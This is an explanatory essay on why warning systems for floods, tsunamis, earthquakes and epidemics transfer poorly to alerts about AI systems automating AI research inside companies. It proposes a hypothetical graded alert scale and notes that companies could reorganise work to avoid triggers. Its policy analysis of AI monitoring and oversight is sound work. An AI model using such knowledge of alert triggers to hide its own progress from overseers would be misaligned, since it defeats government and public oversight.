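# Why alert systems built for natural hazards transfer poorly to AI capabilities developed by companies

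## What an alert system does, and what an AI alert would warn of

An alert system is a standing arrangement for turning observations into public or official warnings, often in grades, with a response attached to each grade. Governments run such systems for floods, tsunamis, earthquakes and epidemics. Some researchers want governments to be able to detect, in a similar way, when AI begins to speed up its own development. That hazard would come from companies, which build AI systems deliberately and hold most of the evidence about them, so the methods used to warn of floods and tsunamis might transfer poorly to AI.

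### A flood warning in five steps

UNDRR's *early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, covers forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness, all meant to let people act before the event. WMO's *Supporting preparedness through MHEWS* (multi-hazard early warning systems), from the World Meteorological Organization, lists four elements: assessing risks, analysing the hazard and producing warnings, spreading those warnings, and putting response plans into action. Comparing the monitoring of a river with that of a company is easier if the work is divided slightly differently, into five steps: observe, compare with past events, apply a trigger, declare, and respond.

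A town on a river may have a gauge some hours upstream. The gauge measures the height of the water in metres at a fixed place, and this measurement is the observation. High water at the gauge is a precursor, meaning an observable sign that tends to come before the event, in this case a flood in the town.

A height of 3.5 metres means little without past records to compare it with. The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-540* describes one way to make the comparison. Engineers establish the river level at which flood damage begins in the town, search the flood records for times the river passed that level, and then check the upstream records for flows that could have forecast the flooding. The same records give a base rate, which is how often an event, or a true alarm, has occurred in comparable past cases.

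The engineers then test several upstream levels to find how much warning time each would have given and what percentage of its warnings would have been accurate. The level they choose is the trigger, meaning the observation or finding that is supposed to set off a warning or a duty to act. It must leave people enough time to move before the water arrives. Engineers sometimes share the choice with others. In Australia, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Flood classifications and river heights*, committees that include local councils, emergency services and water authorities decide which river heights count as each class of flood, so some of the people who set the levels will also have to act on them.

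When the water reaches the trigger, an agency makes a declaration, an official or public statement that the trigger has been met. Natural Resources Wales' *How we forecast floods, issue warnings and assess flood risk* lists three grades of declaration and what to do at each. A flood alert tells people to prepare a flood kit and farmers to consider moving livestock. A flood warning calls for immediate action, such as moving family and valuables to safety and turning off the gas. A severe flood warning means danger to life. California's river forecasters use more grades. The top one in CNRFC's *Flood Threshold Changes Flyer* is major flood stage, when significant evacuations become necessary. The response to each grade is thus largely settled before the rain starts.

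### False alarms and misses

An alert system can warn of an event that doesn't happen, which is a false alarm, or give no warning before one that does, which is a miss. Suppose the town's records cover fifty years and ten floods, and the engineers test three triggers. The numbers here are invented.

| Trigger at the upstream gauge | Warnings in fifty years | Floods caught | False alarms | Misses |
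|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 metres | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3.5 metres | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3.0 metres | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

With the trigger at 4.0 metres, five in six warnings are right, but half the floods come without a warning. Lowering the trigger to 3.0 metres gives a warning before every flood, but two in three warnings are false alarms. This trade-off exists because the upstream gauge predicts floods in the town imperfectly. Some moderate rises end in a flood, perhaps because a tributary below the gauge is also full, while other rises of the same height drain away. Any trigger low enough to catch the rises that cause floods also catches those that don't. A lower trigger also gives the town more time, because rising water reaches the trigger level sooner.

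The best row depends on how much harm a wasted evacuation does compared with an unannounced flood. Forecasters formalise this comparison as the cost-loss rule. Moving the trigger can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the town needs better evidence, such as readings from a second gauge on the tributary.

The river in this example is an easy case because it has flooded ten times, everyone agrees on what a flood is, and publishing the trigger does not affect the river.

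### AI research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including work on their own successors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. There is a wide range of automation between these two stages.

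Companies have already partly automated AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic, collects figures on this progress. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. The systems still have obvious gaps. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

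A government might want warning of this mainly because of a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Chan and colleagues model what happens once AI does all of the research. Each software improvement adds to the effective supply of research labour, but further improvements also become harder to find. A ratio called r expresses the balance between these two effects. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI research gives an r of about 1.4, at which each doubling of software quality takes roughly 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

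Of those 17 months, the first three doublings take more than ten and the last three about two. A warning that arrived after the sixth doubling would give a government about two months' notice of the ninth.

The calculation could easily be wrong, because it leaves out limits on computing power and data and assumes that historical patterns hold for unprecedented amounts of research labour. For two of the three subfields, the uncertainty range also includes values of r below 1, at which no runaway occurs. Still, there is some evidence of acceleration well before full automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation at Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that capabilities are now progressing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that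 AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase.

Faster progress would matter less if everything else sped up with it. Chan and colleagues expect that in some digital fields, such as computer security, attack and defence might keep pace with each other. In biology, by contrast, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years to build. Chan and colleagues advise preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, which resembles the last step of an alert system.

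The remaining reason for wanting a warning is that the work happens inside companies. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model in its own work, often before or without public release. Because new systems go to the company's own researchers first, substantial automation could take place without anyone outside being able to see it. A government that waited for product launches could miss it. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the world cannot currently see inside AI companies.

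On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) linked the speech to recursive self-improvement. Burnham's principle is not yet an alert, because it does not specify what observation would show that control is slipping, or what action should follow.

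### What a graded AI alert might look like

The scale below is hypothetical. Its form is based on flood warnings, and most of its responses come from measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider.

| Hypothetical level | Finding that would trigger it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | At least one company delegates a large part of its AI research to AI systems | Companies report standard indicators of automation to the government |
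| 2. Warning | Progress runs well above its earlier pace, and extra computing power or staff cannot explain the rise | Independent auditors work inside the company; ministries ready their emergency plans |
| 3. Severe warning | AI systems do nearly all the work on their successors, and new generations arrive faster than anyone can test them | The government limits or pauses some research workloads and contacts other governments |

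Writing such a table is much easier than putting numbers in its middle column. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) lists the productivity and oversight figures that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish, and finds that neither company has proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits. Anthropic has a separate threshold for the overall pace of progress, which it says it "may imminently meet." The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

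Some candidate indicators would also arrive too late to be precursors. Defects that slip through because people pay less attention to the code are a sign of weakened oversight, but people can count these defects only after finding them, and by then oversight has already weakened.

A deeper problem with the scale is that it needs a definition of the event it warns of. People can judge a flood warning by whether houses flooded. Chan and colleagues admit that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion, their name for an AI-driven leap that compresses years of progress into months or less, remains a task for future work. Without a definition, people cannot agree on what counts as a false alarm or a miss. It is also hard to judge an alert that people act on. If a government declares level 2, the company slows down, and no leap follows, the alert may have prevented the leap, or there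 may never have been one coming. Flood warnings don't have this problem because evacuating a town does not lower the river.

### Four questions to ask of any hazard

Whether the five steps work for a hazard depends largely on the answers to four questions. The same questions apply to earthquakes, epidemics, car makers, banks and AI companies. "Producer" here means whoever causes the hazard, if anyone does.

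1. Does the thing warned of leave traces that its producer does not control?
2. Are there enough past events to calibrate a trigger?
3. Can the producer change its timing or appearance?
4. Who gains or loses from a declaration?

An alert system starts by observing traces of a hazard. A river has no producer, and anyone may put a measuring post in it. Some traces of AI progress are also public, since outsiders can test a model once a company releases it. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these tests may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. It instead proposes measures that rely on data from inside the company, such as how researchers spend their time and how the company divides its research budget between labour and capital.

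The invented town had ten past floods to learn from, but nobody has a record of even one case in which AI took over AI research. Forecasters can extend trends as a partial substitute for past events, but they cannot tell from a trend line how often a given reading has been a false alarm. Experts also disagree about where the trend leads. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, sets out their differing views on how far AI research could be automated.

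A company can change what observers see, even without meaning to deceive anyone. It decides when to run a test and when to release a model. If the indicator is the share of research done by AI, the company also decides what counts as a piece of research. Anthropic expects its own published measurements to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

A flood warning costs shopkeepers a day's trade but does not affect the river, whereas a declaration about an AI company could bring limits on its research and show rivals that a certain approach works. Concern about helping rivals already affects what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.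 Governments also have their own interests. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

These answers all suggest that alert systems for natural hazards transfer poorly to AI, but this still needs testing and may be true of only some of the five steps. Comparison with past events looks like the weakest step, since no law can supply the missing history. Observation may be easier to fix, because a government can order a company to open its records and can place inspectors in its offices. The response step might even work better for AI than for floods, since a company can stop what it is doing, while a town can only get out of the water's way.

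## Tsunami and earthquake alerts in the Pacific and at Parkfield

Hawaii has had a tsunami warning centre since 1949. It has issued enough alarms, many of them false, for officials to know roughly how far to trust the next one. Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas Fault in California, had a record of just six earthquakes when seismologists forecast the seventh. An AI alert system would start with a shorter record than either, so this section examines how useful past events were to each system.

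### The Kamchatka warning

At 1:25 pm Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, an earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Seismic waves travel more than ten times as fast as a tsunami, so seismologists could locate the earthquake within minutes, while any tsunami would take almost six hours to reach Hawaii. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), a US government office in Honolulu, sent Hawaii's emergency managers twenty messages over the next twenty hours. The arrival time of the first waves comes from *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, a timeline by McCreery, the centre's director. Wave heights below are measured from normal sea level, not from trough to crest.

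| Hawaii time | Evidence | Alert for Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| 1:33 pm | Seismic estimate of magnitude 8.0 | Watch, with the first wave expected at 7:17 pm |
| About 2:00 pm | Nearest deep-ocean sensor records a wave of 0.9 metres | Watch |
| 2:17 pm | Seismic estimate rises to 8.7 | Watch |
| 2:43 pm | Forecast models, after the sensor confirms a major tsunami | Warning |
| About 6:00 pm | Gauge at Midway Atoll records 0.96 metres | Warning |
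| 7:10 pm | First waves reach Hawaii | Warning |
| 8:09 pm | Gauge at Kahului, on Maui, records 1.74 metres, the highest in the state | Warning |
| 10:38 pm | Waves fall below the warning level | Advisory |
| 8:58 am next day | Waves fall below the advisory level | None |

A watch means a destructive tsunami may exist and the centre is investigating. A warning means waves could damage the coast and people should act urgently. An advisory is milder and covers danger to swimmers, boaters and anyone on a beach or in a harbour.

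The centre issued the watch within ten minutes, from seismic readings alone, and badly underestimated the earthquake's magnitude. Its first figure was 8.0 and the final figure was 8.8, which represents about sixteen times as much energy because the scale is logarithmic. Researchers at NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, describe such underestimates as common in the first analysis of large earthquakes. *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015) recounts a dangerous case in 2011, when Japan's forecasters at first underestimated the earthquake and therefore its tsunami. People responded to the warning without urgency, and many of the later, higher figures never reached them.

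Even a correct magnitude doesn't reliably predict the size of a tsunami, because only about 0.1% of an earthquake's energy goes into the wave, and the share varies. The centre therefore needed to measure the wave itself, which it did with a pressure sensor on the deep ocean floor. When a tsunami passes over, the extra water raises the pressure, and the sensor sends its reading to a buoy on the surface, which relays it by satellite. Tide gauges on the coast record tsunamis too, but the shape of the seabed and harbour around each gauge distorts the wave, which doesn't happen in the deep ocean. A reading in one harbour is therefore little help in predicting the height in another.

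Forecasters use a library of simulations to turn the sensor readings into a forecast. NOAA has calculated in advance what tsunami would follow if any one small patch of a fault moved by a standard amount. Suppose patches 1, 2 and 3 would produce the readings g₁(t), g₂(t) and g₃(t) at a given sensor. The software finds the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that bring the sum w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + w₃g₃(t) closest to the real reading. Forecasters then combine the simulations using the same weights to predict the wave heading for every other coast, and a finer model calculates how far the water would run inland. About an hour and a half after the Kamchatka earthquake, NOAA's researchers, working alongside the official forecasters, had settled on a mix of nine patches using readings from three sensors.

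Such forecasts let the centre set different alert levels for different places. Guam had also started with a watch, but the centre moved it to an advisory rather than a warning, and its highest gauge reading was 0.23 metres. Later revisions to the magnitude also mattered less. When seismologists raised it again that evening, to 8.8, the centre left its Pacific-wide forecast unchanged, according to McCreery's *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*.

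In Hawaii, the warning sent people inland, but the city of Honolulu's own review of the evacuation found that many of them had no need to leave (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic*). State transport officials estimated that 92% of the traffic in the jams on Oʻahu was unnecessary. A map with two zones, one for ordinary tsunamis and a larger one for extreme ones, confused many residents and contributed to the problem. Still, the roads in the main zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due, and nobody died in the evacuation.

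The waves differed greatly from place to place. Russian scientists reported splashes of up to 19 metres near the source, according to the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*. On Oʻahu, the waves reached 1.21 metres at the Haleʻiwa gauge on the north shore and 0.33 metres at the Honolulu gauge. Vasily Titov, the NOAA modeller who co-wrote the 2015 history, told NOAA that most of the energy had passed south of Hawaii and that "we did get a bit lucky".

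A narrower evacuation might have prevented Honolulu's traffic jams, but officials had reasons not to try one. In Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025), Laura Kong, who directs the International Tsunami Information Center, points out that only two coastal stations lie between the western Pacific and Hawaii. By the time a wave reaches the one nearer Hawaii, it is an hour or less from Kauaʻi, which is too late to change an evacuation plan. Kong also doubts that people in a panic could follow an order that covered two towns but not a third. Officials also hesitate to cancel a warning unless they are certain that nothing will happen. They have reason to be cautious, because the first wave of a tsunami is often not the largest. At Kahului, the highest reading came an hour after the first waves had reached the islands.

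### Hawaii's record of false alarms

It is not obvious whether the 2025 evacuation was a false alarm. Bernard and Titov count an evacuation as false if the tsunami that follows causes no flooding. The warning centre's staff prefer not to use the term. *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis* (McCreery, Weinstein and Kong, 2025), a set of training slides for officials from other countries, recommends "non-destructive tsunami" instead, because a tsunami did arrive. So people may disagree about whether an alarm was right, even for a physical hazard that gauges can measure to the centimetre.

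Most evacuations used to be for tsunamis that proved non-destructive. Bernard and Titov give a false-alarm rate of 75% for the older system, which relied on seismometers and tide gauges. McCreery and colleagues likewise attribute three in four of Hawaii's evacuations to non-destructive tsunamis.

The most influential of these false alarms came in 1986. Officials evacuated Waikiki and sent all state employees home, and the resulting traffic left cars gridlocked in the evacuation zones. The tsunami arrived when predicted but caused no flooding. Hawaii's government estimated the cost at about $41 million, which *50 Years of PMEL Tsunami Research and Development* (Bernard, Meinig and colleagues, 2023) puts at $112 million after inflation. Business owners and the public were furious. Bernard and Titov consider this false alarm as influential as a major tsunami because it led NOAA to begin the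 research that produced the deep-ocean sensors.

The sensors helped officials decide against an evacuation in November 2003, when an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands sent a tsunami towards Hawaii. A model using readings from two of the sensors predicted waves of only 0.3 metres. NOAA's *Tsunamis* estimates that this decision saved $68 million. In 2011 the sensors helped forecasters predict flooding six hours before the Japanese tsunami reached Hawaii. Officials evacuated the coast, and the tsunami flooded parts of every island without killing anyone there.

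False alarms have continued. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that after a 2010 earthquake in Chile, waves of more than five feet did little damage in Hawaii, and some height predictions were off by as much as 50%. In 2012, officials evacuated Waikiki for predicted seven-foot waves, but none rose above about two and a half feet, according to an update to Civil Beat's *A History of Tsunamis in Hawaii* (2011).

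The share of evacuations that turn out to be needless does not fully measure the sensors' value, because it omits evacuations that better evidence prevents, as in 2003, and alerts that are cancelled early. Ten days before the great Kamchatka earthquake, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in the same area led the centre to issue a watch for Hawaii, which it withdrew in less than an hour, according to Kauai Now's *Powerful quake east of Russia results in no tsunami threat for Hawai‘i*. A full assessment would also include missed warnings. In November 1975, a tsunami that began in Hawaii killed two people who had no warning because of human error.

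### The cost-loss rule

Three wasted evacuations in four sounds like a poor record. The cost-loss rule, mentioned earlier in connection with floods, gives a way to check. Let p be the probability that a destructive wave is coming, C the cost of evacuating, and L the loss that an evacuation would avoid if the wave came. Officials who evacuate pay C whatever happens. Officials who do nothing lose pL on average. They should therefore act when

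p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

Suppose an evacuation costs $50 million and would avoid a loss of $1 billion if a destructive wave arrived. The first figure is close to Hawaii's estimate of $58.2 million for an evacuation in 1996, which appears in *U.S. Tsunami Preparedness* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The cost is 5% of the avoidable loss, so officials should evacuate whenever the probability of a destructive wave is above 5%, and the system would break even with nineteen false alarms in every twenty. If one alarm in four is true, each evacuation costs $50 million and avoids an average loss of $250 million.

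L covers only the loss that people can avoid by acting. Damage to beach hotels doesn't count, because hotels can't be moved. An evacuation mainly saves lives, so officials have to put a value on lives before they can use the rule.

The rule also determines which trigger the invented river town should choose. Lowering the trigger from 3.5 metres to 3.0 produced sixteen extra warnings, two of which (12.5%) correctly predicted floods. A town with a 5% threshold should use the lower trigger, even though two-thirds of all its warnings will then be false. A town where evacuating is expensive, with a threshold of 20%, should keep the trigger at 3.5 metres.

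The rule is harder to apply in Hawaii for two reasons. First, emergency experts told GAO that false alarms might lead people to ignore later warnings. If half the residents stayed at home next time, an evacuation might avoid only $500 million of loss, and at the same cost the threshold would double to 10%. Second, the rule adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all, but a hotel owner loses a day's business while a swimmer might die. Local officials in places that depend on tourism told GAO that businesses were reluctant even to post information about tsunamis, in case it scared visitors away.

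### How much a record of past alarms is worth

Officials need an estimate of p to use the rule, and they can get one from past alarms. Bernard and Titov give the 75% false-alarm rate without the number of evacuations behind it, but the precision of the estimate depends heavily on that number. The table compares records of different sizes, assuming that exactly a quarter of the alarms in each were true. The last column gives the standard "exact" 95% confidence interval.

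| Past alarms | True alarms | 95% interval for the true-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| 4 | 1 | About 1% to 81% |
| 20 | 5 | About 9% to 49% |
| 100 | 25 | About 17% to 35% |

The interval leaves out rates that would make the record very surprising. If the real rate were below 9%, for instance, fewer than one in forty runs of twenty alarms would contain five or more true ones. If it were above 49%, runs with five or fewer true alarms would be just as rare.

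With twenty past alarms, the rate is still very uncertain, because the interval runs from 9% to 49%. But the whole interval lies above the example's 5% threshold, so officials should evacuate wherever in it the real rate falls. With four alarms, the interval includes rates on both sides of 5%, so the data don't settle the decision. With no past alarms, the data don't rule out any rate. Officials can still act, but they have to estimate the rate from theory, expert judgement or another hazard they consider similar, and someone who distrusts the theory has no record to check it against.

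A short record can also make a warning system look worse than it is. GAO counted sixteen tsunami warnings that US centres had issued to states since 1982, mostly for tsunamis that would have started nearby, and none was followed by a destructive tsunami. The same calculation for zero true alarms in sixteen gives an interval from 0% to about 21%. Sixteen false alarms in a row are therefore compatible with a true-alarm rate four times the example's threshold.

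These intervals are reliable only if future alarms resemble past ones, and they resemble them less whenever engineers improve the system. A 75% false-alarm rate from the tide-gauge era, for example, is a poor guide to warnings that also use deep-ocean sensors. Forecasters who lack a long record sometimes choose to warn too often. Japan's first instrumental system, which opened in Sendai in 1941, used a chart based on four earlier tsunamis, and its operators preferred issuing too many warnings to missing a tsunami. That was reasonable because acting on a warning was easy compared with the losses it could prevent.

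### Parkfield's late earthquake

A tsunami warning goes out after the earthquake has happened, and people across the ocean have hours to respond. Warning of the earthquake itself is much harder because someone has to predict it. Parkfield looked like the best place in the United States to try.

The fault at Parkfield had produced significant earthquakes in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them average just under 22 years, which puts the next earthquake in about 1988. The US Geological Survey (USGS) expected it between 1983 and 1993. According to the USGS account of the experiment, the agency's director publicly announced a 90% probability in April 1985. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* and newspapers of the time put the figure at 95%.

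Both figures were high for a forecast based on so few dates. The gaps between earthquakes had ranged from 12 to 32 years. If the gaps follow a bell curve, five with this much scatter give a 95% range of roughly zero to 44 years for the sixth, which extends to 2010. A ten-year window made sense only if the fault was much more regular than its history suggested. Seismologists also had some physical evidence. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) describes ground measurements consistent with a locked patch of fault that had by then built up as much movement as the 1966 earthquake had released. This showed that the fault could break, but not when.

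USGS filled the Parkfield area with instruments to catch any precursor. They recorded small earthquakes, strain in the rock, water levels in wells, changes in the Earth's magnetic and electrical fields, and creep, the slow slipping of one side of the fault past the other. USGS published criteria that linked these readings to graded alerts. Creep at a single site could trigger level D, a low grade, if it exceeded 1 millimetre within seven days and kept up that pace for more than ten. Level A, the highest grade, meant a stated 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, and California's emergency office would then warn the public. If 72 hours passed without the earthquake, USGS counted the alert as a false alarm, so nobody could argue afterwards about what the warning had meant.

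Stating a probability also let each organisation apply the cost-loss rule to its own situation. In March 1991 the state told the San Francisco fire department that there was an 11 to 37% chance of the Parkfield earthquake within 72 hours. According to a notice reproduced by the Museum of the City of San Francisco, the department responded by filling its fuel tanks, testing its generators and checking its flashlights. Filling a fuel tank costs so little that even an 11% chance of a distant earthquake could justify it, though that chance would hardly justify evacuating a city.

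The first level A alert came on the night of 19 October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake that scientists thought might be a foreshock. Reporters and researchers crowded into Parkfield, a town of 34 people, to wait (Los Angeles Times, 1992). No magnitude 6 earthquake came within the alert's 72 hours, or by the end of the year, the deadline federal seismologists had been giving. A swarm of earthquakes prompted a second level A alert in November 1993, and again no large earthquake followed (Los Angeles Times, *Swarm of Quakes Triggers Alert in Central State*).

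These two alerts were false alarms, but they were weak evidence against the figure of 37%. If that figure was correct, two alerts in a row would still both be false about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). The method used for Hawaii gives an interval from 0% to 84% for zero true alarms in two. Parkfield's written rules and dense instruments could not make up for the shortage of past alerts. Experts who evaluated the experiment for USGS nevertheless considered it a success as public policy, and described the 1992 alert as a realistic "fire drill" for the state's response plans. They also recommended reviewing the thresholds for each alert level. The San Francisco museum is more critical, saying that the expected earthquake's failure to occur embarrassed USGS politically and led to the loss of the experiment's funding.

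The magnitude 6 earthquake struck in September 2004, 38 years after the last one and more than a decade after the forecast window closed. The instruments that remained at Parkfield recorded no foreshock and no useful change in strain, creep or magnetic field beforehand. The alert system had produced false alarms and then failed to warn of the earthquake, at the site seismologists had chosen as their best chance of success.

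### Why the failures were still useful

Parkfield shows that not every weakness of an AI alert can be blamed on companies building AI. Forecasters of natural hazards can also have only a handful of past events and no reliable precursor. Seismologists at Parkfield had a precise definition of the event, a place to watch and six earlier examples, and they still failed to forecast it correctly. An AI alert would start without the definition or the examples.

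Mistakes in earthquake forecasting are easier to learn from because a fault does not react to being watched. Before the alerts began, California's emergency office mailed a brochure about the forecast to more than 122,000 households. USGS published the amount of creep that would trigger each alert level. Neither the brochure nor the published thresholds could affect when the fault moved or how much it crept beforehand. When the instruments showed nothing useful in 2004, seismologists could conclude that any precursor was absent or too faint to detect, because the fault could not have adjusted its creep to avoid an alert.

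The same advantage helped Hawaii improve its tsunami forecasts after the 1986 evacuation. Engineers worked out why tide gauges had been misleading, moved the measurement to the deep ocean, and tested the new forecasts on one tsunami after another. In eight early tests from 2006 onwards, the forecasts agreed with coastal gauges to within about 80%. An improvement that worked for one tsunami was likely to work for the next, since installing sensors doesn't change how tsunamis behave. But progress was slow, and AI may not allow as much time for trial and error. Seventeen years passed between the 1986 evacuation and the one that officials avoided in 2003, and Parkfield provides a test only once every few decades.

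AI might be easier to warn of than an earthquake in one respect. If automation builds up over months inside a company, a government could try to detect it after it has started, as the Pacific centre detects a tsunami with seabed sensors, instead of having to predict it. But unlike a tsunami, a company that knows what triggers an alert can reorganise its work to avoid it. The absence of an alert could then mean either that nothing is happening or that the company has moved the activity out of view.

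## SARS in 2002 and 2003, when a government held the evidence

Governments can hide natural hazards too. In April 2003, inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visited hospitals in Beijing to look for cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new at the time. One hospital loaded its SARS patients into ambulances and drove them around the city until the inspectors had gone. SARS was a natural hazard, like a tsunami or an earthquake, but Chinese officials controlled the patients, the case counts and the laboratory samples, and they had reasons to keep quiet. Epidemic alert systems have therefore already faced part of the difficulty of watching AI companies.

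### Twelve weeks in Guangdong

The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in mid-November 2002. According to a political history of the outbreak in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), Chinese health workers noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December. Experts from the province and the national health ministry investigated, and their report, marked top secret, reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January 2003. Nobody with the authority to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most health workers were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

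On 11 February, twelve weeks after the first cases, Guangdong's health officials held press conferences and WHO received its first official report, of 305 cases and five deaths. According to the Institute of Medicine, however, the ministry informed WHO around 7 February. China soon added that the outbreak was coming under control, and WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) relayed that assessment on 14 February. On 23 February, after some newspapers questioned the government's handling of the disease, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped them from reporting on it.

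Under Chinese law, any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke first risked punishment. A separate law listed the diseases that local officials had to report. SARS was not on the list because nobody had known it existed, so although Guangdong had observed the outbreak, the law did not require its officials to report it.

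Some of the damage also came from ignorance. The top-secret report did not mention that the disease seemed very contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers. Canada, with a much freer press, also struggled to control SARS. In the Institute of Medicine's account, SARS was in this sense "a natural disaster, not a humanmade one". But secrecy made the disaster worse. Because the report was classified, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces or warn neighbouring Hong Kong. When a Beijing hospital admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors knew little about what they were treating.

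### What reporting would have cost

Provincial officials considered the local economy when they decided whether to publicise the outbreak, and they had some grounds for worry. When local media first acknowledged the disease on 10 February, residents cleared pharmacies of antibiotics and flu medicine, and some cities ran out of vinegar, whose fumes official advice had recommended as a disinfectant. On 2 April WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its history. The outbreak took an estimated 0.7 percentage points off China's economic output for 2003. That figure includes harm from the epidemic itself, some of which earlier reporting might have prevented.

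The political calendar added to the pressure. The National People's Congress was due to install a new government in March, and Chinese leaders believed that economic growth depended on social stability. Officials at every level also feared losing a promotion if bad news came from their area. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the national leadership, and the city's military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. The people with the most authority to make a declaration may have been among the worst informed. On 2 April the premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a meeting that declared, based on a ministry briefing, that SARS was under effective control.

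The cost-loss rule helps to explain why even an honest official might have stayed silent. In the tsunami example, which counted everyone's losses alike, evacuating was worthwhile at any probability p above 5%. Suppose instead that a province bears the whole cost C of a declaration but only a share k of the avoidable loss L, because most of the victims will live elsewhere. An official who cares only about the province will act when

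p × k × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / (k × L).

If k is one tenth, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%, so an official could assess the disease correctly and still warn far too late for everyone else.

### Rumours, news reports and travellers

Outsiders had a first hint of the outbreak in November 2002. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government and WHO had been developing since 1997, searches news reports for signs of disease, and analysts review what it finds. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, credit GPHIN with detecting an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong on 27 November. Some of them worked at the Canadian agency that runs GPHIN.

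*Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004), written by two WHO staff members, gives a less flattering account. The news reports described an outbreak of influenza. WHO asked China for information on 5 and 11 December. On 12 December, China replied in detail that its laboratories had examined 23 samples of influenza virus, that all but one were the common type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. This reassured WHO, but investigators later concluded that influenza and SARS had probably been spreading through Guangdong at the same time.

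The December reply may well have been honest, since Chinese health workers were only beginning to notice the new disease. GPHIN had given WHO a reason to inquire, but WHO asked about influenza, and the reply dealt with that. Examining samples of influenza virus could not reveal a different illness.

The next hint was a rumour posted on 10 February 2003 to ProMED, an email list on which doctors and others share news of outbreaks. The post, preserved in *Pneumonia* (Cunnion and Soo, 2003), was a request for information from Stephen Cunnion, a physician. He had received an email that morning about an acquaintance from a teachers' chat room, who said that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. He had searched ProMED's archive and found nothing. The post also included a statement from Hong Kong's health secretary, who praised the territory's disease surveillance and asked the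 public not to be unduly concerned. The same day, WHO's Beijing office received an email describing more than 100 deaths.

China's official report came a day after the ProMED post, as *Early inklings about SARS* (2003) pointed out that March. Burki's history of ProMED, *Unfettered flow* (2023), opens with the chat-room message. But a one-day lead is small, and the post probably did not force the disclosure. Text messages about a "deadly flu" had been circulating in Guangzhou since 8 February, and according to the Institute of Medicine's account, they were what made provincial officials speak publicly.

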